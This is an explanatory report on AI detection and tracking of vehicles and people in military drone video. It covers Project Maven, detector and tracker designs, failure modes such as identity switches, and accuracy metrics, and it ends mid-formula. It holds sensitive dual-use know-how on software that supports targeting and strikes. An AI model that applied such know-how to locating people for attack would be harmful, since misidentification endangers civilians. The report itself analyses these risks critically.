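# AI target detection in full-motion aerial video: accuracy, operator workload and the risks of automated localisation

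## What is full-motion video, and why use software to watch it?

Full-motion video (FMV) is continuous video from an aircraft's daylight or infrared camera, usually with data on the aircraft's position and where the camera is pointing. Much of it comes from drones such as the American Predator and Reaper, and some from crewed aircraft. "Full-motion" refers to the frame rate. *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation*, a 2012 RAND study for the US Air Force, uses the term only for video of at least 24 frames a second, about the rate at which movement looks fluid. The Predator and Reaper cameras ran at 30. Armed forces use this video to learn the daily routine of a neighbourhood, follow a car, look for people burying bombs and watch over troops on patrol. Since 2017 the United States has also used software to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in the video.

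A satellite photograph shows a wide area at one instant, whereas FMV shows a small area for hours, so a viewer can see which car left a yard and where it went. The view is so narrow that people in the trade compare it to looking through a soda straw. According to RAND, an FMV camera covers tens or hundreds of square metres, while at the same resolution Gorgon Stare, a wide-area sensor that the Air Force began to fit to Reapers in 2011, covered several square kilometres. Its successor, ARGUS, had a 1.8-gigapixel camera and could cover more than 100 square kilometres. Wide-area sensors have lower frame rates (Gorgon Stare took two frames a second), and their full image was too large to fit on one screen or to send to distant analysts in real time, so the plan was to send cut-out pieces.

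Because the view is narrow, an operator who follows a car away from a house stops watching the house. If a man walks out of the frame and a man walks into it a minute later, there is no footage of the interval to show whether they are the same man. Anyone relying on the video alone cannot see a family just outside the frame.

### Who watches

Two operators, a pilot and a sensor operator, control a Predator or Reaper from a ground station that may be on the other side of the world. The analysts who interpret the video mostly work elsewhere, in the Air Force's case at the sites of a network called the Distributed Common Ground System. The military calls the network's work processing, exploitation and dissemination. Processing turns sensor data into a usable form, exploitation is the analysis, and dissemination gets the result to whoever needs it, often a unit waiting on the ground.

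In the crews that RAND described, at least one analyst watched the video at all times, another talked to the aircraft's operators and the supported unit, and a supervisor oversaw both. The official standard was seven people, but most of the larger sites had only three or four.

*Flexibility Versus Expertise* (Hollock, 2017), an Air Force major's study of how the service employs its imagery analysts, contrasts FMV analysis with the older job of reading still images. A still-imagery analyst receives one scene at a time, looks up the history of the place and writes a report, usually without great urgency. An FMV analyst may watch the same street for an entire shift while nothing happens, or may have to follow a car chase or a firefight and report it as it unfolds. Predators and Reapers also carry weapons, so before the pilot fires, the FMV analyst must warn of any risk to civilians and any possible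 breach of the law of armed conflict, a duty the still-imagery analyst does not have.

Much of the rest is drudgery. General John Shanahan was the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme to automate part of this work. He said that analysts spent 6 to 11 hours at a stretch in front of a screen, doing what photographic interpreters had done in the Second World War (AIwire, 2017). Allen (2017), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described analysts counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or a PowerPoint slide.

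### More video than people

In 2010 General David Deptula, then the Air Force's intelligence chief, warned of "swimming in sensors and drowning in data". Air Force Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* (2012) took up his warning. Around that time, US aircraft over Iraq and Afghanistan were collecting more than 10,000 hours of motion imagery a month. By 2017 Hollock put the Air Force's monthly figure at over 30,000 hours.

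Each additional aircraft needed more staff. RAND calculated that keeping one Predator or Reaper camera over a place day and night took up to 192 people, including 30 FMV analysts, after allowing for shifts, leave and illness. RAND then multiplied those 30 by the roughly 3,900 camera views that the Air Force expected to have by 2015 and got 117,000 analysts, a third of the active-duty force. It called this a fictitious "scare number" and noted that crews of the size actually in use would halve it. A similar figure still appeared in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Focusing ISR* in 2013, where Deptula's successor, General Larry James, said that the service had about 6,000 analysts and would need over 100,000 by about 2015.

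It never got them. The network had 5,400 staff in 2017, and the shortage seems to have been mainly in wide-area imagery. Thirty thousand hours a month is about 41 cameras running without a break. At 30 analysts each, the cameras would need some 1,200 people, which a network of that size could plausibly find. Nearly all of the 3,900 views were to come from the wide-area sensors, each of which would produce ten or more pictures at once. So the Air Force could keep somebody watching each live FMV feed, but not all the wide-area imagery, and it had little time left to go back through recordings. This may be why RAND wrote that analysts had to observe all the motion imagery collected, while Allen wrote five years later that nobody looked at most of the sensor data. (Allen was also counting drones outside the Air Force.) Recordings are valuable because they can show what led up to an attack. After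 a roadside bomb went off in Iraq, analysts could rewind the video to see who had planted it and where they had come from, if a camera had been pointing there.

Giving each analyst more screens would have been cheaper, but people miss more when they watch several at once. RAND cited experiments from the early 1970s in which guards in British prisons watched staged footage and pressed a button when they saw something suspicious. They caught every incident with one screen, 83 to 84 per cent with four or nine, and no more than 64 per cent with sixteen. The percentages will not carry over exactly to aerial video, because prison cameras are fixed and aircraft cameras move. RAND still concluded that the Air Force was right to keep one analyst on each live feed that mattered, which left software as the alternative to more screens.

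### Attempts to automate the watching

In 2008 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked for proposals for a programme called VIRAT, the Video and Image Retrieval and Analysis Tool. Analysts at the time searched old footage by fast-forwarding through it or looking up typed notes. DARPA wanted them to be able to search by content, such as every clip of three or more people standing together, and to receive live alerts of events, such as a person entering a building. The activities it hoped to recognise included digging, loitering, exchanging objects and forming a convoy.

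The US Army's Advanced Video Activity Analytics, in testing by 2015, gave video-analysis programs from different makers a common format. Engineers could then chain the programs together (one to steady the picture, one to find movement, one to outline whatever moved) and store the results in a searchable database. Its designers wanted to get through more video per hour of human labour. They also foresaw that a badly adjusted detector would fill the database with worthless entries, which is still a problem, and they looked to confirmation by analysts to keep those entries manageable. RAND returned to the subject in *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)* (Millard, Menthe and colleagues, 2013), which assessed tools that might help analysts to find, identify and track objects in live and archived video.

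VIRAT's planners were optimistic about object detection. They assumed they could largely rely on existing technology, and declined to fund research on detection except where recognising an activity required it. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, recalls that the target-recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s failed when weather, lighting or terrain changed. When the Pentagon tried again in 2017, it started with detection. It now had deep learning, in which a program learns to recognise objects from large numbers of labelled examples.

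This was Project Maven, which Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work founded on 26 April 2017 with a two-page Department of Defense memorandum, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team's first task was to "augment or automate" the processing, exploitation and dissemination of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State, beginning with object detection, classification and alerts. Work wanted to reduce analysts' workload, get more usable intelligence from the video and improve military decisions. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, said in a Department of Defense news story that July, *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, that the team would start with 38 classes of object and aimed eventually to have one analyst do two or three times as much work.

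People first had to label more than 150,000 images by hand. The first algorithms reached analysts in December 2017, working on video from the ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. By May 2018 they were in use at five or six locations in Africa and the Middle East, an officer on the team told Defense Daily. Allen put the early cost at about $70 million. For fiscal 2020, the Pentagon's budget document *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)* listed $221 million.

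The Pentagon chose drone video deliberately. According to Allen, outside experts had advised it to begin with a narrow, data-rich problem in which no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm. Counting cars fits that description, but nothing in the software limited it to such low-stakes work. The analysts who counted cars also had to warn pilots about civilians, using the same video, and Allen noted that drone footage can help to decide whether a person is taking part in hostilities and is therefore open to attack.

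### One truck, from pixels to a possible strike

Suppose a Reaper drone is circling a town when a pickup truck pulls out of a yard. The truck is a small patch of pixels in each frame. Software produces a detection by drawing a box round the patch and attaching a class label ("truck") and a confidence score, usually a number between 0 and 1. It then links the boxes in successive frames into a track, a series of detections that it treats as one object. A program computes the truck's coordinates on the ground from its place in the image, the aircraft's position and the angle of the camera. In Maven's first deployment, a Navy and Marine Corps tool called Minotaur computed these coordinates and showed the object on a map, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

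The label doesn't show what the truck is doing, so the analyst now has to work out whose yard it was, who got in and what they loaded. Even identifying an object takes more detail for an attack than for ordinary analysis. Pierson gives the example of tanks, where "tank" is often enough for an intelligence report but an attacker may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90.

Before anyone may attack, the military requires positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the object is a lawful target. What analysts see on the video can contribute to it, as can electronic signals and other sensors. A score of 0.95 for "truck" is not enough, because it concerns only the kind of object, and whether a truck is a lawful target depends on who is using it and for what. The United States has no single procedure for positive identification. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike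 and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), each combatant command, the headquarters responsible for a region or a function, sets its own. Under the same instruction, positive identification is not primarily the job of the staff who estimate harm to civilians, so they can do their calculations correctly for a truck that has been misidentified.

The commander then decides whether to strike, which involves checking the truck against the rules of engagement and the list of protected sites, choosing a weapon, and weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Meanwhile somebody has to keep the truck in view, because the identification is reliable only if they are still watching the same truck. Under American doctrine, a crew that loses track of the truck should find and identify it again. All this can take days, or very little time if the camera and the missile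 are on the same aircraft.

Software now detects objects, tracks them and computes their coordinates. It also helps with the later steps towards an attack. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, suggests targets, ranks them by priority and recommends weapons for them. Formally, people still make the analyst's judgements and the positive identification, and decide whether to attack. Cukor said in 2017 that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". A ranked list that a person approves is arguably consistent with that, but it is much closer to selecting targets than drawing boxes was. Progress has also been uneven. Pierson writes that, as of January 2026, American analysts still did most of their imagery searches by hand.

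### False alarms, misses and the threshold between them

Software produces far more candidate boxes than anyone would want to see, so users set a confidence threshold and the screen shows only the detections that score above it. A false alarm is an alert where there is no target, and a miss is a real target that the software doesn't flag. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that the software finds.

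Take an invented case, a stretch of video in which 50 trucks pass.

| Confidence threshold | Alerts | Correct | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 14 | 36/40 = 90% | 36/50 = 72% |
| 0.4 | 75 | 45 | 30 | 5 | 45/75 = 60% | 45/50 = 90% |

The detector is the same in both rows. Lowering the threshold found nine more trucks but added 26 false alarms, and whether that is a good trade depends on what the alerts are for. An analyst searching for a missing convoy might gladly accept it. Precision also depends on how busy the road is. If only 10 trucks had passed, and the same walls and shadows had set off the same 30 false alarms, the lower threshold would have given 9 correct alerts out of 39, a precision of 23 per cent. FMV analysts mostly watch quiet roads. A single figure for "accuracy", like the roughly 80 per cent that the press reported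 for Maven's first algorithm, does not show how many targets were missed, how many alerts were false or how busy the scene was.

The first question, then, is whether the boxes, tracks and coordinates are correct, and it has several parts. The second is how a steady supply of them affects operators, who may find their work lighter or may stop checking. The third is what happens when a detection contributes to a strike, since a false alarm could lead to an attack on a family in a truck.

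## How does software find and follow objects in video from a moving aircraft?

Most systems use one program, the detector, to draw a box around each object it finds in a frame, and another, the tracker, to link those boxes across frames into tracks. Both work better when an object fills more pixels, a measure called pixels on target.

### Pixels on target

A hypothetical drone flies 5,000 metres above a road with its camera pointing straight down. The picture is 1,920 pixels wide, and with a 5-degree field of view it covers 437 metres from side to side, or 23 centimetres per pixel. A car 4.5 metres long is 20 pixels long in the picture, and a person's shoulders are about 2 pixels wide. Zooming in to 1 degree makes everything five times larger, but the picture then covers only 87 metres. Doubling the altitude at the same zoom halves the size of everything in the picture.

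Cameras on these aircraft usually look out at a slant. At 60 degrees from the vertical, with the drone at the same height, the car is 10,000 metres from the camera and appears half as long as it did from directly above. If it points away from the camera, foreshortening halves its length again. *Ground Sample Distance Constrained k-Coverage Viewpoint Planning via Set Multi-Cover Formulation* (2026) gives the general formula:

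ground distance per pixel = 2R × tan(θ/2) ÷ (w × cos α)

R is the distance from the camera to the target, θ the field of view, w the image width in pixels and α the angle from the vertical. The cos α term accounts for foreshortening, so it does not apply to anything lying across the line of sight.

| Camera angle and field of view | Car side-on (pixels) | Car pointing away (pixels) | Standing person (pixels) |
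|---|---|---|---|
| Straight down, 5° | 20 | 20 | 2 (shoulders) |
| Straight down, 1° | 99 | 99 | 11 (shoulders) |
| 60° slant, 5° | 10 | 5 | 3 (height) |
| 60° slant, 1° | 50 | 25 | 16 (height) |

*HEROIC* (2026), which describes a search system for a team of robots, sets 30 pixels as the minimum. In the table, only the car reaches that, and only at the closer zoom. One advantage of a slanting view is that it shows the side of a vehicle as well as its roof. But the same truck then looks different from every direction, and the detector has to recognise it from all of them.

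### From pixels to a box

A detector is a neural network that learns from labelled frames. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Decoupling Ego-Motion from Target Dynamics via Dual-Interval Motion Cues for UAV Detection*, trained a small one on 4,841 frames of drone video in which people had drawn boxes around ten classes of object, including pedestrians, cars, vans and trucks. The network's own boxes are useless at first. For each batch of frames, the training program computes the total error between the network's boxes and the human ones, then adjusts the network's parameters (about three million here) to reduce that error slightly. Wang and Zhang ran this process over the whole set 200 times. The trained network can output only those ten classes, so a vehicle of a kind that nobody labelled gets the nearest label or no box at all.

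The network first extracts features from each new frame. Small filters slide over the picture and respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, such as a windscreen between a bonnet and a roof. This produces a grid of numbers describing each part of the picture. The network uses these numbers to compute the position and size of possible boxes, with a score for every class. The highest-scoring class becomes the label, and its score becomes the confidence score.

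The YOLO family ("you only look once") does all this in a single pass. Neighbouring cells of the grid often produce boxes round the same car, so most versions finish with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any that overlap it heavily. This step takes time, and *Real-Time Oriented Object Detection Transformer in Remote Sensing Images* (2026) notes that it can give unstable results in dense scenes. If two lorries are parked close together, for example, it may delete the correct box round one of them.

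Detectors in the DETR family (short for "detection transformer") are trained not to produce duplicates. The network starts with a fixed number of slots, called queries, each of which can hold one object or none. It compares every query with the whole picture and with the other queries. During training, the program pairs each labelled object with exactly one query and counts any duplicate as an error. According to *Cost-Efficient Multi-Scale Fovea for Semantic-Based Visual Search Attention* (2026), this design can use relations between objects across a scene, while YOLO relies mainly on local detail, but the original DETR was slow to train and weak on small objects.

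Later versions of these families are more alike. RT-DETR made the transformer design fast enough for live video, and YOLO26 dropped the clean-up step, as *Open-Vocabulary vs Supervised Learning Methods for Post-Disaster Visual Scene Understanding* (2026) describes. Speed still matters on a drone. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a computer small enough to fly, Wang and Zhang ran a small YOLO detector at 41 frames a second and a large RT-DETR at 18. The RT-DETR was more accurate, but it had ten times as many parameters and had already been trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, so the result is weak evidence of which design is better.

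### Why small objects disappear

Many detectors shrink each frame before processing it, often to 640 pixels across, which leaves the 20-pixel car in the example only 7 pixels long. The network's layers then merge neighbouring pixels until each grid cell covers a block 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide. This helps with large objects, which a few cells can summarise, but the 7-pixel car fills less than one cell and blends with the road around it.

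Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *LiG-DETR* that small objects left only faint, scattered traces in the internal features of a DETR-type detector. Converting the features to a finer grid recovered little because the detail was already lost.

The usual remedy is to slice the frame into tiles and run the detector on each. *GeoScope* (2026) calculates the effect for an overhead image 10,000 pixels on a side. A car that is 15 pixels long in the original shrinks to about 2 pixels when the software fits the whole scene into a 2.5-megapixel picture, but is about 45 pixels long in an enlarged crop. Enlarging the crop keeps the network from averaging away detail that the camera captured, but adds no new detail.

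Slicing an image into tiles takes a lot of computation because the detector has to run on each tile. *VehAnchor* (2026) cuts large images into tiles of 1,024 pixels that overlap by a quarter, so an image 4,000 pixels square needs 25 runs. The program then has to merge the results, because a car on a boundary may appear in two tiles. The detector also processes each tile without the rest of the scene.

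LiG-DETR, published in October 2026, slices the picture but makes only one set of predictions. The network processes the whole frame at reduced size, along with enlarged patches of it. The software then puts the features from the patches back in their original places, and a single decoder produces boxes from the combined grid. On a desktop graphics card, the detector that Zhang and colleagues started from needed 125.6 billion arithmetic operations per image and ran at 51.6 frames a second. Enlarging every patch raised the accuracy score for small objects by about half, but required 642.4 billion operations and cut the speed to 18.0 frames a second. Doubling the width and height of the whole input gave almost the same accuracy as enlarging the patches, but required 851.8 billion operations and ran at 11.8 frames a second.

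Another setting reduces the computation to 284 billion operations by enlarging only the quarter of the patches with the most fine contrast. It kept most of the gain on the test images, which showed ordinary street scenes. A vehicle under netting or in deep shade has little contrast, so this setting might well skip the patch that contains it.

### Finding objects by their movement

An object too small to recognise may still stand out because it moves. With a fixed camera, software can subtract one frame from the next and keep whatever changed. When the camera is on an aircraft, everything in the picture moves, so the software must first correct for the camera's movement.

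Wang and Zhang's program picks out distinctive points in two frames, such as the corner of a road marking, and matches them. It then computes the geometric transformation, called a homography, that fits most of the matches, and uses it to warp the older frame into line with the newer one. It subtracts one frame from the other, and whatever still differs has probably moved. The program compares the current frame with the previous frame and with the frame five back, and keeps only pixels that changed in both comparisons. Comparing with the previous frame gives an accurate position but a lot of noise, while comparing with the older frame gives a strong signal but leaves a ghost where the object used to be. The detector then gives extra weight to the areas where the program found movement.

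Motion cues brought a modest benefit. Accuracy over all confidence thresholds improved, but at a threshold of 0.4 the detector with motion cues found 28,051 labelled objects, compared with 28,280 for the plain detector. It also missed about a fifth of the objects that the plain detector found. Some of these misses may be due to chance, since separately trained networks tend to disagree about borderline objects. Motion cues also don't help detect stationary objects, such as parked trucks.

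A homography is exact only if the ground is flat or the camera rotates without moving. When the aircraft moves sideways, the top of a tall building shifts against the street behind it, and the software may mistake this shift, called parallax, for a moving object. In *Spatial Pyramid Context-Aware Moving Object Detection and Tracking for Full Motion Video*, Poostchi (2017) reduced these false alarms by using a map of building footprints to mask out the buildings.

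Traffic can also spoil the alignment. The software chooses the transformation that fits the most matched points, so if many vehicles move together, it may align the frames to the vehicles instead of the road. *Consensus Capture in Reference-Based UAV Video Stabilization* (Fonod and Geroliminis, 2026) measured this in video from drones hovering over intersections in South Korea. With one fast matching method, ORB, the fault appeared in 28 of 304 pairs of frames that contained a group of vehicles moving together. The typical error was 18.8 pixels, about a metre on the ground, and the software's usual checks on the quality of the fit didn't reveal it. Masking out the vehicles before matching fixed the problem.

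Twenty-two of the 28 cases came from a single scene, and the best of the slower methods did not need the masks. But Wang and Zhang used ORB for their onboard version because it took 27 milliseconds a frame, while their more precise method took 135. A convoy in a narrow FMV view could fill more of the picture than the traffic did in Fonod and Geroliminis's wide shots, which would probably make the fault more likely. If the software aligned the frames to the convoy, the trucks would appear to stand still and the road would appear to move.

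### Linking boxes into tracks

*Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (Chou, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical tracker of the kind that links a detector's boxes from frame to frame. For each existing track, it predicts where the box should be in the new frame, assuming that the object keeps its present speed and direction. It then compares each prediction with each new detection by the distance between their centres, the overlap of their boxes and the similarity of the objects' appearance, which the network reduces to a list of 64 numbers for each object. The program combines these measures into one mismatch score, with weights of 0.5 for distance, 0.1 for overlap and 0.4 for appearance, and chooses the set of pairings with the lowest total.

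Detections with a confidence score of 0.6 or more can start a new track, which the tracker confirms after three matches in a row. Detections between 0.3 and 0.6 can only extend an existing track, which helps when a car is half hidden by a tree and this lowers its score. The tracker ignores detections below 0.3. If no detection matches a track, the tracker keeps predicting the object's position and deletes the track after 30 frames, which is one second of ordinary video.

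Suppose two similar white cars drive side by side at 54 kilometres an hour towards a bridge 12 metres wide. Seen from above, the bridge hides them completely for about half a second, or 15 frames. While they are hidden, the camera swings by 0.04 degrees. From 5,000 metres up, that shifts the picture by 3.5 metres on the ground, the width of one lane, so the left-hand car appears where the tracker predicted the right-hand one would be.

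In Chou and colleagues' scheme, each of the three distances runs from 0 (a perfect match) to 1, and the tracker rejects any pairing whose weighted total exceeds about 0.64. If the left-hand car scores 0.1 on all three distances against the right-hand car's track, the total is 0.1 and the tracker accepts the wrong car. The right-hand car is now one lane away from its own predicted position. Because the boxes do not overlap, its overlap distance is 1, and the program also sets the appearance distance to 1, however alike the images are. With a motion distance of 0.4, the weighted total is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the tracker rejects the right-hand car.

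This is an identity switch, a tracking error in which one object's track continues on another object, or one object receives a new identity. Here, the right-hand car's track continues on the left-hand car, and the right-hand car gets a new number. If the right-hand car had come from a house under surveillance, that history would now be attached to the wrong car, and the number on the screen would not have changed. A difference in colour would not have prevented this, because even at the maximum appearance distance, the wrong pairing would have had a matching cost of only 0.46. Matches that fail the appearance check are rare, though, at 0.3 per cent of the main matches in Chou and colleagues' test. Aligning the frames first would remove the effect of the swing, provided the alignment was correct.

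A wider bridge causes a simpler failure. At the same speed, a 20-metre bridge hides each car for just over a second, long enough for the tracker to delete both tracks and give the cars new numbers when they come out. Chou and colleagues show a real vehicle that received a new number after 50 frames out of sight. They also ran six trackers on two videos, each showing three vehicles passing under bridges. One tracker, OC-SORT, kept all three identities in one video and lost all three in the other. Chou and colleagues' own tracker kept all six, but six vehicles are too few to rank the trackers.

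Camera shake causes identity switches in the open too. In *JitTrack*, Shan and Zhang (2026) found that the switches in a standard set of drone videos often came when the camera was moving sharply. Their DETR-type tracker corrects all its object queries for the camera's movement and carries them over to the next frame, so it needs no separate matching step. They tested it on a drone that had to follow one target while a distractor kept walking across it. The tracker they had built on failed in all ten flights, and the new one succeeded in nine.

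### Military vehicles at five frames a second

These trackers mostly assume 25 or 30 frames a second. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (Kostiv, Adamovskyi and colleagues, 2025), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and the Ukrainian Catholic University, describes a tracker built for about five. Ukrainian drones film at 30 frames a second or more, but processing every frame of so many streams takes too much computing, so the software skips most frames.

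At 30 frames a second, a car doing 54 kilometres an hour moves half a metre between frames, and its old and new boxes overlap by 80 per cent of their combined area. At five frames a second it moves three metres and the overlap falls to 20 per cent. Any turn of the camera can reduce the overlap to zero. Predicting the car's next position from its last few also becomes unreliable.

Kostiv and colleagues therefore matched vehicles by learned features alone. Labelling the same vehicle through a whole video is slow, so they used single labelled frames, training the network to give similar features to the same vehicle and different features to different ones. Because two tanks of the same type look nearly identical from the air, the features include some of the surroundings, such as terrain, nearby structures and the vehicle's position relative to them.

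The researchers tested the tracker on 119 combat videos from Telegram, X and YouTube. When they shrank the frames from 1,280 to 320 pixels across, identity switches rose only from 471 to 510. They took this as evidence that the tracker relied heavily on the surroundings, because the vehicles had become tiny. That is plausible, but they did not report a test with the surroundings removed. The tracker has no long-term memory, so it struggles to recognise a vehicle that returns after more than a couple of seconds out of the picture. It has similar trouble matching one vehicle across two drones' cameras.

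### Detectors that take a text prompt

An ordinary detector has a fixed list of classes, while an open-vocabulary detector accepts a phrase such as "overturned vehicle". Open-vocabulary detectors build on vision-language models, which learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures to represent images and words as comparable lists of numbers. The detector converts the phrase and each region of the frame into such lists, then draws a box around any region whose list is close enough to the phrase's. *UAV-OVVIS* (2026) extends the idea to drone video, where the software must find, outline and follow whatever the text describes.

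Models trained on ordinary photographs currently do badly on aerial images, where a car shows its roof and not its wheels. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five of these models on drone and satellite images. One, Grounding DINO, found 218 of 86,558 objects when the prompt listed all 80 classes in the collection. When prompted with one class at a time, and only with classes that were in the image, it found 3,409 and still missed 96 per cent of the objects. Much of the trouble therefore lay in telling similar class names apart, although an analyst would not know in advance which classes were present.

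Some detectors accept text prompts but recognise only a fixed set of classes. Microsoft's *FMV Grounding*, a detector for full-motion video, has six: person, vehicle, bike, aircraft, ship and maritime objects. A prompt can restrict it to some of these classes but cannot add a new one, which Microsoft presents as a way to keep the output focused and auditable. The restriction has some merit. An open-vocabulary detector prompted with "insurgent's truck" may well draw a box round an ordinary pickup, because its score measures only how well the pixels match the words.

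### On the aircraft or on the ground

Software on the aircraft processes the camera's original picture and keeps working if the radio link fails, but it has to run on a small computer that draws on the aircraft's power. Computers on the ground can run larger models, but the video that reaches them has usually lost detail, and a target that covers only a few pixels may no longer be visible. *Real-Time Foreign Object Recognition Based on Improved Wavelet Scattering Deep Network* (2025), a paper on power line inspection, notes that live video from drones is usually below 1080p and heavily compressed. Kostiv and colleagues had the same problem with streamed combat footage.

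Onboard computers no longer limit small detectors much. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports 24 frames a second on a Jetson Orin Nano drawing 11.4 watts. Vision-language models are much slower. In *Cloud, Edge, or Split?*, Azimi, Farahani and colleagues (2026) timed a very small one answering questions about inspection photographs, using bandwidth figures from a recorded 4G connection.

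| Where the model runs | Delay on a poor link (2.1 Mbit/s) | Delay on a good link (65 Mbit/s) | Data sent per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the drone | 2.77 s | 2.73 s | 10 kB |
| On a server | 3.87 s | 0.77 s | 821 kB |
| Split between them | 3.59 s | 2.17 s | 376 kB |

In the split arrangement, the drone turns the image into features and the server does the rest of the processing. This was never the fastest option, but it used about 40 per cent less of the drone's energy than running everything on board. Azimi and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and a military data link may behave quite differently from 4G. *Graph Neural Assisted Actor-Critic for Latency-Efficient Edge Vision System* (2026) describes another hybrid, which sends only the regions with small objects to a server and processes the rest on board at lower resolution.

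The choice also affects what the analyst can check. A drone that sends only labels and coordinates saves a great deal of bandwidth, but nobody on the ground can see the images they came from. Delay also matters if the target is moving. In the 3.87 seconds the server took on the poor link, a truck travelling at 54 kilometres an hour would have moved 58 metres from where the software put the box.

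## How is the accuracy of detection and tracking measured?

To score a detector, testers have people draw a box round every object of interest in a set of frames. They then run the software on the same frames and compare its boxes with the human ones, which they treat as the truth. They calculate precision and recall from this comparison, after deciding how close two boxes must be to count as a match.

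### When a box counts as correct

Testers usually measure how closely a detector's box matches the true box by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0. Testers most often require a score of at least 0.5 to count a detection as correct.

If the software draws a box of the right size, 12 pixels square, but places it 3 pixels too far to one side, it shares 9 × 12 = 108 square pixels with the correct box. Together the two boxes cover 144 + 144 − 108 = 180 square pixels, so the IoU is 108 ÷ 180 = 0.60. The same 3-pixel error on a box 100 pixels square gives an IoU of 9,700 ÷ 10,300 = 0.94. At a threshold of 0.5, the small box can be up to 4 pixels too far to one side and the large one up to 33.

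Objects this small are common in aerial images. In the 500 real scenes that *TOGBench* (2026) uses to test computer-generated aerial pictures, the median object is about 12 pixels across. At 23 centimetres per pixel, as in the earlier example of a drone at 5,000 metres, an error of 3 pixels is about 70 centimetres. That hardly matters to an analyst who wants to know whether there is a car on the road.

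IoU is also zero both for a box just beside the object and for one on the far side of the picture, as *MVA 2025 Small Multi-Object Tracking for Spotting Birds Challenge* (2025) points out. *TOGBench* avoids this by comparing centres, and accepts a detection whose centre lies within about one object's width of the true centre. This is lenient, because a 12-pixel box displaced by 12 pixels doesn't overlap the object.

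### Average precision

Precision and recall change with the confidence threshold, so researchers usually report average precision (AP), a single number that covers all thresholds. As *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes, a program calculates AP by ranking the detections by confidence score, recalculating precision and recall as each one is added, and taking the area under the resulting curve.

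Here is an invented clip with five trucks and six detections. Each detection that overlaps a truck overlaps a different one.

| Confidence score | IoU with a truck | Correct at 0.5? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | Yes | 1/1 = 100% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | Yes | 2/2 = 100% | 2/5 = 40% |
| 0.80 | 0 | No | 2/3 = 67% | 2/5 = 40% |
| 0.70 | 0.72 | Yes | 3/4 = 75% | 3/5 = 60% |
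| 0.55 | 0.30 | No | 3/5 = 60% | 3/5 = 60% |
| 0.40 | 0.57 | Yes | 4/6 = 67% | 4/5 = 80% |

Each truck accounts for a fifth of the recall. For each fifth, the program takes the best precision at that recall or higher, which gives 1, 1, 0.75, 0.67 and 0, the last for the truck that the detector never found. The average, 0.68, is called AP50 because a match required an IoU of at least 0.5.

If the testers accept an IoU of 0.25, the box with an overlap of 0.30 counts as correct and the score rises to 0.90. If they require 0.75, only the top detection counts as correct and the score is 0.20. Many papers, including *Boundary and Position Information Mining for Aerial Small Object Detection* (2026), also report the average over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. For these six boxes, that average is 0.31. The same output can therefore score 0.90, 0.68 or 0.31 depending on the overlap rule, so an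 average precision reported without that rule means very little.

The ten-threshold average depends on how precisely boxes are placed, and the same error in pixels lowers the score more for small objects. The 12-pixel box that was 3 pixels out fails at seven of the ten thresholds, while the 100-pixel box with the same error fails at one. *Moving Like a Human* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) describes a detector small enough to run on a cheap drone that follows one person. The detector scored 0.694 at an IoU of 0.25 and 0.434 at 0.5. Many of the failures at 0.5 were therefore loose boxes around people the detector had found.

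Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of the AP scores for each class of object, so a class with a handful of examples counts as much as one with thousands.

*Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) raises the more basic objection that AP depends only on the order of the detections. Squeezing all the confidence scores in the table into the range from 0.50 to 0.51, in the same order, would leave the AP at 0.68. AP therefore does not help a user choose a confidence threshold, and it does not show whether a score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of being right.

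### Scoring tracks

A tracker can find every truck in every frame and still mix them up. The oldest of the three scores in common use, MOTA (multi-object tracking accuracy), simply adds up the errors:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false alarms + identity switches) ÷ labelled boxes

Each missed or false box counts as one error here, so a truck that the software overlooks for 100 frames adds 100 misses. But an identity switch adds only one error, however long the truck keeps the wrong number.

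IDF1, the identification F1 score, pairs each real object with at most one track for the whole video:

IDF1 = IDTP ÷ (IDTP + ½ IDFN + ½ IDFP)

IDTP is the number of the tracker's boxes that match the object their track is paired with. IDFN is the number of labelled boxes without such a match, and IDFP is the number of the tracker's boxes without one.

Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, argued that MOTA gives too much weight to detection and IDF1 too much to identity. Their own score, higher order tracking accuracy, combines a detection score (DetA) with an association score (AssA):

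HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

DetA = TP ÷ (TP + FN + FP)

AssA = the average, over all correct boxes, of TPA ÷ (TPA + FNA + FPA)

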